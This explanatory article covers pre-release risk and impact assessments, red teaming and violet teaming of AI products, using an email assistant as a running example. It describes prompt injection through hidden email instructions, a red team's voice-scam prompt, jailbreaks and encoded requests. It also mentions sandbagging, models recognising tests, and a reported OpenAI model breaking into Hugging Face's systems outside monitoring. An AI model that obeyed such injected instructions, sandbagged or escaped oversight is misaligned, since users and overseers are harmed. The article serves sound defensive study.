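# Risk and impact assessments, red teaming and violet teaming before the release of AI products

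## What the three practices are and where their names come from

Before a company releases an artificial intelligence (AI) product to anyone outside the company, its staff can look for possible harm in three ways. In a risk assessment or an impact assessment, they reason on paper about what could go wrong and for whom. In red teaming, they attack the product, or pay others to attack it, to see how it fails. In violet teaming, they help the people and institutions that the product might endanger build their own defences. The terms for the assessments come largely from product safety, and the colour names come from military war games by way of computer security.

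For example, a company might build an email assistant on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a great deal of existing text. The assistant reads the user's inbox, summarises long threads and drafts replies in the user's own style. A fraudster would find those abilities just as useful. Given a target's employer, a colleague's name and a few old messages, the assistant could draft a plausible request for an urgent payment, and a different one for each of a thousand targets. The fraudster could be a customer who asks for the drafts outright, or an outsider who sends a customer an email with instructions hidden in its text, hoping the assistant will obey them.

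### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards, gives the usual definitions of harm and hazard. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. In the email assistant, the hazard is the ability to write convincing messages in somebody else's voice, and the harm is what happens to a person who believes one. A fraud victim mostly loses money, which doesn't fit this definition of harm well. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, uses a broader definition in its 2021 risk lexicon. That definition also counts mental, social and economic damage, so it is more useful for AI products.

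Severity is how bad the harm would be, and likelihood is how probable it is. ISO/IEC split likelihood into three parts: how far people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. For the assistant, these are how many people a fraudster could reach with it, how often it gives the fraudster a usable message, and how often the recipient or their bank notices in time. The company can do a good deal about how often its product produces a usable message but much less about whether recipients and banks notice, which is the problem violet teaming addresses.

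Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act uses this definition (European Commission, *Article 3*), and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most capable AI models, applies it to those models. The definition leaves some questions open. For instance, engineers may give a model a goal that only approximates what they want, and it is unclear whether this is a hazard in itself or only in a system intelligent enough to scheme. The paper gives this as an example of inconsistency in current hazard analysis. Likelihood is also hard to estimate, because a new AI product has no accident record. Where data are missing, OPSS recommends using expert judgement, giving the reasons for the estimate and stating how uncertain it is.

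Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has taken measures to reduce it, and it is never zero. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context under the current values of their society. They advise against the label "safe" because buyers may take it as a promise of no risk, and they prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". Deciding to release a product therefore means judging its residual risk tolerable, which depends on values as well as facts. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions by AI developers before release.

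### Assessments, benchmark tests and red teaming

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what could go wrong, how likely and how severe it is, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/IEC divides it into risk analysis, in which assessors identify hazards and estimate the risk, and risk evaluation, in which they decide whether that risk exceeds the tolerable level. OPSS instead treats evaluation as a separate step that follows the assessment and takes policy and public attitudes into account. Readers of a company's risk assessment may therefore want to check whether it judges if the risk is acceptable or only estimates the risk.

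An impact assessment starts with the people a system will affect. The international guidance is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025). Its headings cover intended and unintended uses, the places and languages in which the system will operate, the people directly affected and others with an interest, failures and foreseeable misuse, and the measures the organisation will take. The assessment should cover benefits as well as harms. For the email assistant, the affected people include the customer's correspondents, whose messages it reads even though they never chose to use it.

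A benchmark test is a fixed set of questions or tasks. Testers put the same prompts to every model and score the answers, usually by machine. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Britain's online safety regulator, describes one such test from the ML Commons working group, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Because the prompts do not change, observers can compare models, but the test covers only harms that its writers had already thought of.

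In a red-teaming exercise, people search for ways to make a particular system fail, often with the help of automated tools, and change their approach based on what they find. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at Microsoft of whether a language model could run a spoken scam from beginning to end. The team wrote a prompt that assured the model that nobody would be harmed and listed persuasion techniques. The model complied, and the team then connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software so that it could hold a conversation aloud. A demonstration like this shows that a harm is possible, but it doesn't measure how often real people would fall for the scam.

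Red teams can imitate ordinary users as well as attackers. Microsoft's testers, for example, also play a person in distress who turns to a chatbot for advice, because a product can do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

The results of one activity can be used in another. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a weakness found by a red team can become an item in a new benchmark, and Bengio and colleagues list impact assessments, benchmarks and red teaming together as methods of analysing risk. Benchmark scores, records of successful attacks and accounts of the people affected are all evidence for a risk assessment, in which someone has to reach a conclusion. However, Ofcom observes that the results of two red-team exercises are hard to compare because the attacks are custom-made. A red team that finds nothing also has not shown that the risk is low.

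### Models and products, providers and deployers

A model is the program that turns an input into an output. A product, often called a "system" in the technical literature, consists of one or more models and everything else that makes them usable, such as an interface, filters, databases and connections to other software. The same model can be used in a creative writing tool and in a tool that summarises patients' records, and the second can do far more damage.

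Testing a model is therefore no substitute for testing the product. In one video-processing product, Bullwinkel and colleagues found an outdated software component that let an attacker upload a specially made video file and possibly use it to reach the service's internal resources. Questioning the model would not have revealed this flaw. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. Conversely, a trick that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product because a filter stops it.

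The email assistant needs both kinds of test. A company can learn whether the model will write a fraudulent message on request by testing the model alone. But it has to test the product to learn whether a stranger's email can make the assistant slip a malicious link into a summary, because that danger comes from feeding strangers' mail to a model that struggles to tell its instructions from the text it is processing. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) want testers to also question the whole system, from the first idea to its retirement, including whether the problem needs AI at all.

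The AI Act also distinguishes between the organisations involved. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A downstream provider builds a model into a system, whether or not the model is its own. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If one company trains a language model, a second builds an email assistant from it, and a bank gives the assistant to its staff, the first two are providers and the bank is a deployer.

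Each company involved knows and can change different things. The company that trained the model can retrain it. The maker of the assistant decides which mail it may read and whether it can send anything on its own. The bank knows which of its employees can authorise a payment. Ofcom considers red teaming suitable for both developers and deployers, and thinks that most firms, even small ones, could do some useful red teaming.

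### Where the colours come from

Majumdar and colleagues trace the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game the Prussian army used in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the United States government with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The term "red team" dates from the 1960s.

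Military red teaming includes more than playing the enemy. After the attacks of September 2001 and the later intelligence failures over Iraq, the American military trained officers to challenge their own side's assumptions, and called this red teaming too. The British Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2026) uses the term in this wider sense, in which independent people apply critical thinking to an organisation's plans, programmes and ideas.

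Computer security adopted the narrower sense. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams, which acted as attackers to test classified systems. In June 1997 the agency played the red team in Eligible Receiver, a Defense Department exercise with mock cyberattacks. In this setting, the blue team builds and runs the defences of the system under test. In purple teaming, the two teams work together and share findings as they go. The red team can repeat an attack while the blue team adjusts its detection software until it catches the attack. This removes the element of surprise, and teams that work so closely may come to share blind spots.

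Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. The team first looked for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning models, and harmful content later became a growing part of its work. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Elsewhere, the practice spread after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. By July 2024, according to Ofcom, every major model developer claimed to do some form of red teaming.

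The roles have become less distinct as red teaming has moved into AI. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to product teams, while Ofcom describes red teams that also fix what they find. Majumdar and colleagues make a broader criticism that AI companies mostly attack what they have already built, and so lose the older habit of questioning the plan.

Violet teaming is a recent addition, and the term is used in two senses. Aviv Ovadya uses it to mean finding how an AI system might harm an institution or public good, then helping to build defensive tools with the same system. Alexander Titus and Adam Russell use it to mean combining red and blue teaming with social, ethical and policy questions throughout a technology's design.

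### The order of work before release

Companies differ in the details, but the work usually runs in this order:

1. Describe the product. Staff write down what it does, who will use it, for what purpose, and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Fraud with an email assistant is easy to foresee.
2. Assess it. They identify the hazards and the people affected, estimate likelihood and severity, and choose what most needs testing.
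3. Attack it. The red team at Microsoft starts from a harm that could occur in the world and works backwards to the ways in which someone could bring it about.
4. Repair it. ISO/IEC put a change of design first, protective devices second and information for users last, because devices can fail and people ignore instructions. The assistant's maker might remove its ability to send mail without approval, then add a filter for fraudulent requests, and only then write a warning.
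5. Retest it. The testers repeat the attacks that worked, try new ones, and check that the repair has not caused another problem. A filter against fraud might also block a landlord's honest reminder about unpaid rent.
6. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so judges the residual risk, and releases the product, limits who can have it, or holds it back. Ofcom advises firms to reserve the option of stopping a roll-out if the weaknesses are excessive.

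Teams often attack, repair and retest a product several times. Bullwinkel and colleagues call these rounds break-fix cycles and used them on Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. A company can also start red teaming much earlier, on the product's description, as Majumdar and colleagues prefer.

Violet teaming in Ovadya's sense would take place while the company repairs the product. By then the company knows what harm the product could do, and outsiders still have some time to prepare. It is most useful when repairs to the product cannot remove the danger. For example, if one assistant refuses to help a fraudster, the fraudster can try another, and the intended victim is no better protected than before. Violet teaming in Titus and Russell's sense has no single place in the order, because it accompanies the design from the start.

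For the email assistant, the results would look like this:

- Risk assessment: an estimate of how likely and how severe personalised fraud would be, with a verdict on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- Impact assessment: an account of who would gain and who could lose, including recipients who never signed up, and what the company will do about it.
- Benchmark test: a score for how often the model refuses a standard set of requests for fraudulent messages.
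- Red teaming: the prompts and hidden instructions that made the assistant help with a scam, with the steps to reproduce each one.
- Violet teaming, in Ovadya's sense: a tool, built with the same model, that helps banks or mail services to recognise such messages.

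## How providers run risk and impact assessments, from their own documents

Companies that build AI models publish many of the forms and policies they use to assess those models. These documents describe two main methods. In an impact assessment, staff start with a product's uses and ask whom each use could harm. In the threshold method, they start with a dangerous ability, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and test whether a model has it. Companies use impact assessments mostly for everyday harms and thresholds for disasters.

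Both methods use terms from the AI Risk Management Framework (2023), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework divides the work into four functions. "Map" means describing the system, its setting and the people it affects. "Measure" means testing the system and estimating its risks, and "manage" means ranking those risks and acting on them. "Govern" covers the roles, rules and oversight that the other three depend on. Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page sorts the company's tools under map, measure and manage. NIST's Generative AI Profile (2024) adds twelve risks that generative models create or worsen, including confident false statements, leaks of personal data and users' over-reliance on the models. The framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

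### An impact assessment, step by step

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a blank form that the company first wrote for its own teams. Under Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, a team must fill in the form while it is still defining the product's purpose and requirements. The team must then get reviewers' approval before development starts, when dropping a feature still takes little work.

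**Intended uses.** The team names and describes each intended use, then answers a full set of questions about it. The email assistant from the previous section has at least two uses, summarising threads and drafting replies, which can go wrong in different ways. For each use, Microsoft first asks how the system will solve the problem and reminds the team that there may be other valid ways to solve it. At this point, a team might drop a plan to summarise two-line emails with a language model.

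**Affected people and the harms to each.** Next the team lists the stakeholders for that use and the possible benefits and harms to each. Microsoft's *Harms modeling* provides questions for this step about what customers value, how they should benefit, and how the technology could hurt them. The team then considers people who are not customers. When the assistant drafts replies, the customer saves time but might send a promise they never meant to make, and the recipient might act on it. A customer who writes in a language the model handles badly gets poorer drafts for the same price. This raises a question of fairness that an average quality score would hide.

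The international standard for this work, ISO/IEC 42005, gives teams a similar structure. According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025), a description by Britain's standards body, it includes a template in an annex and a taxonomy of harms and benefits in areas such as fairness, reliability, security and privacy. A taxonomy is useful mainly because engineers tend to think of failures they have seen before. It can prompt a security specialist to consider fairness, though the team still has to imagine the particular harm.

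**Failure and foreseeable misuse.** Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide*, which accompanies the form, treats the effects of failure and misuse separately. An AI assistant fails, for example, if its summary leaves out the sentence that cancels a payment. A fraudster misuses the assistant by having it imitate a colleague, even though the product is working as designed. Better accuracy would reduce the first harm but might increase the second.

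Microsoft gives sensitive uses of AI a higher level of review. These are uses that could affect a person's legal position or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* illustrates the process with a face-recognition case. An employee submits the case through a central tool. A "Responsible AI Champ", working with the company's Office of Responsible AI, gathers the facts, assesses the effect on individuals and society, and looks for guidance in similar past cases. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ takes it to a working group of Aether, the company's internal committee on AI ethics. Using past cases makes decisions faster and more consistent, but it helps least with kinds of harm that are new to the company.

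**Mitigations and sign-off.** At the end, the team lists every harm it has found and writes beside each a preliminary mitigation, which nobody has yet built or tested. It also checks which goals of the Responsible AI Standard apply to the product, and then the reviewers sign. In its newer *RAI Assessment Template* for software projects, Microsoft wants the assessment to produce "backlog items", which are entries in the engineers' to-do list. A mitigation in that list is more likely to be carried out than one recorded only in an assessment form.

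ISO/IEC's guidance for anyone who develops, provides or uses AI systems leaves more of this to the organisation, which decides who assesses, who approves and what counts as a sensitive use. The guidance also explains how to fit the assessment into an existing risk management system. Otherwise, if a product also needs privacy and human-rights assessments, three teams could interview the same engineers about the same data.

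Microsoft's teams must review the assessment form at least once a year, whenever they add an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage, for example from a trial with selected customers to general sale. These rules cover planned changes, but a use that customers invent prompts a review only if somebody notices it and adds it to the list of intended uses.

### One entry worked through

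Suppose the maker of the email assistant adds a chat window where customers can talk to the model about anything. This is a new intended use, so the team reopens the assessment. Some customers will write about suicide or self-harm, so the team adds an entry for that risk. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Open conversation in the chat window |
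| Affected people | Customers in distress, and their families |
| Harm | An answer that encourages self-harm or puts the person off seeking help |
| Exposure | 2 million conversations a week, of which 0.5% touch on the subject: 10,000 |
| Before mitigation | The model answers 2% of these harmfully: 200 a week |
| Mitigation | Further training, and a filter that replaces risky answers with details of a crisis line |
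| After mitigation | The model answers 0.2% harmfully: 20 a week |

The number of harmful answers is estimated by multiplying the number of conversations by the share on the subject and by the failure rate. This gives 2,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.02 = 200 harmful answers before the mitigation and 2,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.002 = 20 after it. The 90% reduction sounds like a good reason to release the chat window.

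Whether 20 harmful answers a week is acceptable depends on how severe the harm is. If the answers were merely tactless, most companies would accept them. But if one harmful answer in 500 contributes to a serious injury, the team should expect the product to contribute to about two serious injuries a year, since 20 answers a week is 1,040 a year. The reviewers might refuse to accept that and ask for a further measure, such as handing these conversations to trained staff.

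The 0.2% is also an uncertain estimate. If testers tried 1,000 relevant prompts and found two harmful answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on prompts like theirs would be about 0.02% to 0.7%, or 2 to 72 harmful answers a week. Even if they had found none, a true rate of 0.3%, or 30 harmful answers a week, would still be compatible with their result.

The interval accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, not for differences between testers and customers, who may write in slang or return to the subject after an hour of talking about something else. The exposure is also a guess. If the chat window attracts lonely people and 2% of conversations touch on self-harm, the same failure rate will produce 80 harmful answers a week. A careful team would therefore record a range, state which assumption matters most, and decide in advance what to do if the early weeks show that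 assumption was wrong.

### Thresholds for severe risks

A company can monitor harmful chatbot answers because they happen every week. It has no such data on epidemics started with a chatbot's help, and it cannot wait to collect any. The threshold method therefore assesses whether the model could give this help if someone tried hard to get it, rather than how often that happens.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to severe harm that is new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is new if nobody could have caused it in that form with earlier tools. Three abilities currently meet these criteria, and each has two levels.

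| Ability | High | Critical | Required at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a threat without a person | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
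| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Strong security |

OpenAI's rule for all three abilities is to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the company itself writes the standard that would end the halt. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company had not yet said what those safeguards would be and had given no details of its capability tests.

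To measure how dangerous a model could be, testers use a version that hardly ever refuses, because a determined attacker may well find a way around refusals. They also give it the best available tools. They first run automated tests, with scores set in advance that count as warning signs. If the results are unclear, they can add slower work, such as red teaming by experts or studies in a biology laboratory. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

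Safeguards also need evidence that they work. OpenAI groups them by the claim they support: that malicious users cannot obtain the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. To test the first claim, red teams can record how much effort a successful attack takes. To test monitoring, they can count the accounts they open without detection, and the company can measure how long it takes to close a known loophole. OpenAI used to just repeat the capability tests on the protected model, but it has abandoned that practice and now calls it flawed. A low score may mean only that the testers did not try to get past the model's refusals.

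OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff, reads one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision.

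OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less when the same ability is available elsewhere. But each company that lowers its safeguards for this reason gives others grounds to lower theirs.

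OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet the company's legal obligations, says more about how it accepts residual risk. OpenAI leaves a safety margin, and may treat a model as over a threshold when it cannot prove that the model is below it. It took this position on GPT-6 Astra in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and later released the model as its first at the Critical level, with stronger safeguards. For each model whose risk it accepts, the company records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

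Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern but calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In the third version, from September 2025, these cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the speeding up of AI research. The framework takes a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Staff run tests meant to warn them before a model reaches a level. If it reaches one, they recommend a degree of protection against theft of the model and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Internal governance bodies review the safety case before external release and, for some levels, before large-scale internal use.

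Anthropic introduced the first policy of this kind in September 2023. By the time the research institute GovAI published its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies had followed. Early versions of Anthropic's policy worked much like OpenAI's. When a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to meet a set of safeguards it called an AI Safety Level. In May 2025, for example, it adopted the third level, with stronger protection against theft and filters against requests for help with weapons.

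Anthropic redesigned its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The policy, now in version 3.4, separates the safeguards the company recommends to the whole industry from what it promises to do alone. Its own promises centre on a public plan of safety work and regular risk reports. One goal in the plan, which Anthropic has since completed, was an internal report on how a different policy on keeping user data could improve its safeguards. The policy still has thresholds, and Anthropic revised those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons during 2026. The thresholds are now used more to inform a written argument about risk than to trigger particular safeguards.

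One part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that models might act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic defends a series of claims there, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that its monitoring would probably stop most serious attempts at harm. It also lists weak points in the argument. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make their good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they behave outside tests. Readers can challenge each step of this argument more easily than they can challenge a bare statement that a model is below a threshold.

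Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the decisions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to represent the public interest, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

Critics have asked what is left of the original commitment. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, concedes that Anthropic had allowed people to believe it would stop development on its own under certain conditions. GovAI prefers candour about this to promises that the company would not keep. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. These views can both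 be right, because the new policy probably describes more accurately how Anthropic will behave and for that reason gives outsiders less to hold the company to. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

OpenAI also announced in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as release. A model that can attack computers may be dangerous while its developers are still testing it, so an assessment that begins shortly before release would come too late. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents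 before they continue a major training run.

### What each method catches and misses

An impact assessment is good at finding harms to people whom the developers would otherwise overlook, such as the recipients of the assistant's emails. It also covers small harms that add up. But it depends on a list of uses, and no such list is complete for a general-purpose model. Nobody at the email company would list "explaining how to culture a virus" as an intended use, and few would think to list it as a misuse. A threshold test would still find this ability, because testers look for it whatever the product is for.

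The threshold method leaves out some serious harms because its threshold is so high. If fraudsters used the assistant to take $2,000 from each of 100,000 people, the total loss would be $200 million, less than a thousandth of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI says it handles lesser harms through other safety work, but those harms do not trigger the framework's formal reports and decisions.

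The criteria also exclude some harms that are large but gradual. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its risks needed solutions from society as a whole. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer treat mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but without defined levels. It describes its approach there as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it. Google DeepMind does set a level for manipulation. Two companies with similar products can thus disagree about whether the same ability is a severe risk, and a reader who looks only at the highest threshold a model has crossed would miss this.

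Testers will also place a model below a threshold it has reached if they fail to draw out an ability. A model might perform worse on purpose when it detects a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes this, or else by assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

The two methods are also carried out by different companies. The maker of an email product usually cannot run a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so it has to rely on what the developer says about dangerous abilities. But it knows its customers, whom the developer mostly doesn't know. A later section covers experiments on assessment tools, which are relevant to how many harms such teams find.

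### Legal duties in December 2026

Until recently almost all of this was voluntary. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since 2 August 2025, although models on the market before that date have until August 2027. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Providers can show they comply by following the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which asks for a written framework and a report on each model. The Act also requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. This applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The requirement was to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament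 and the member states agreed in May to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to frontier models, the most capable ones, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's own framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths, which is why the company now keeps two documents with different definitions. Companies can be fined up to $1 million per violation for making false statements about catastrophic risk or failing to follow their published framework, so a court can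 now examine commitments that were previously only promises.

### What these documents can show

A published form or policy is good evidence of what a company says it will do, for example that OpenAI's chief executive may overrule the safety committee, or that Microsoft expects a review each year. It does not show how carefully a particular team filled in the form. Microsoft warns in its newer template that an assessment cannot certify that a system is completely safe or fair.

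*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. The dispute could not be settled by reading OpenAI's framework, since its text was the same whether or not the team still existed.

A company can also follow its process and still be wrong. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous before one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the company's chief scientist, that the model that escaped was not under that monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities. The safeguards were based on a mistaken judgement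 about risk. To discover such an error before an incident, a company needs people who will test the judgement itself, from its own red team or from outside groups such as METR, an evaluation group that reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026.

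## How providers run red teaming, from the teams' own accounts

An assessment gives a company a list of suspected harms, which a red team then tries to cause. Three large providers have described how their teams do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, explain how OpenAI recruits and equips outside testers, which it has done since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, describe a team that imitates criminals, hostile states, political hackers and malicious insiders.

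Microsoft's team draws eight lessons from its experience. Testers should learn what a system can do and where people will use it, and they rarely need advanced mathematics to break it. Red teaming differs from benchmark testing. Automation lets a team test more, but human judgement remains crucial. Harmful content is common and hard to measure, language models add new security risks to existing ones, and the work of securing a system never ends.

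### Scope and threat model

A red team first decides which harm to test for, who might cause it and by what route. Security specialists call this a threat model. Microsoft's team starts from the harm, as described earlier, while Google's starts from the attacker. Google's team defines who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, then works out the steps they would have to take. Ahmad and colleagues suggest a question for each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In cybersecurity, for example, testers might ask whether a model makes an attack cheaper or lets a less skilled person carry one out.

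Defenders of ordinary software can consult a long record of breaches. Real attacks on AI systems were still rare in early 2026, according to Fabian and Rosenblatt, so Google's team has fewer to imitate. The team uses published research and the company's threat intelligence to separate practical attacks from theoretical ones.

Microsoft's team describes an attack under five headings: the system; the actor the team imitates; the tactics, techniques and procedures; the weakness that makes the attack possible; and the impact. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as gathering information. A technique is a method for completing that stage, and a procedure is the exact steps, which let someone else repeat the attack. Where possible, the team matches its tactics and techniques to entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attacks from the research organisation MITRE.

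In the hidden-instruction attack on the email assistant, the actor is a scammer and the weakness is that the model confuses the scammer's instructions with its own. The impact depends on the scammer's goal, such as stealing data or installing malicious software. Recording the weakness separately from the impact is useful because the product team has to repair the weakness, sometimes with more than one mitigation.

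Bullwinkel and colleagues set out five operations in this form:

| System | Actor | Weakness | Possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Hostile user | Insufficient safety training, especially for images | Content that helps with illegal acts |
| Language model connected to speech software | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | Financial loss or identity theft |
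| Chatbot | Person in distress | Poor safety training | Harm to the person's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Bias in the model | Pictures that reinforce gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Hostile user | Outdated software component | Access to the service's internal resources |

In two of the five, the actor is an ordinary person who means no harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for harmful content to reach such a person by accident than for an attacker to extract it. Most safety research still assumes an attacker.

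A team also has to decide which tests to leave out. Large models can often read text in unusual encodings, so an attacker might use one to disguise a forbidden request. A small model may not understand the encoding, in which case testing it for this weakness would waste time. Other useful abilities can also create weaknesses. In Microsoft's Phi-3 series, the larger models generally followed instructions better, which made them more helpful but may also have made them easier to jailbreak (to get past their safety training with a prompt).

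Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to try simple methods first. Researchers have developed attacks that use a model's internal calculations to search for an effective input, but these need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. Real attackers tend to use simpler methods. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that had apparently fooled a machine-learning detector of phishing sites, and found that their makers had used tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

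### Choosing the testers

The choice of testers depends on the product. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, the company was more concerned with misleading pictures and how pictures represented different groups of people. OpenAI's staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen them.

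External testers may be individuals, academic groups, specialist firms or members of the public competing for a prize. They can supply expertise the company lacks, for instance in medicine, law or a region's politics. They also reduce real and perceived conflicts of interest. Internal teams are more practical early on, or when confidential technology or legal obstacles prevent outsiders from testing.

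However, Ahmad and colleagues warn that outside testers who see a model early may gain an unfair advantage in their research or business.

Microsoft's guide for companies that build on its models, *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, recommends mixing experienced attackers with ordinary users who had no part in developing the product. Attackers know how to look for ways round a filter, while ordinary users are more likely to notice when a reasonable question gets a hurtful answer. The guide also suggests that organisers consider moving testers to a different kind of harm in each round. This brings in fresh ideas, but testers need time to learn the new subject.

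### What the testers can reach

Testers can work on anything from an unfinished model to the released product. Ahmad and colleagues compare four stages:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Which abilities and risks are emerging, in time to influence training | It is hard to use, may not show the model's full abilities and needs extra engineering work |
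| Unreleased model with some safeguards, such as refusals | How well the refusals work, and what further training has added | Customers will get something different |
| Unreleased model with product safeguards | Whether filters and similar protections work | It may lack the monitoring and enforcement that follow release |
| Released product | How everything works together, including tools and enforcement | Users already have it |

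Early testing leaves the most time to fix problems, but later training may make its findings obsolete. A report therefore has to state which version the testers attacked. This is still necessary after release, because a provider may sell one model in several forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has extra protections in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a team that attacked only Mythos would learn little about them.

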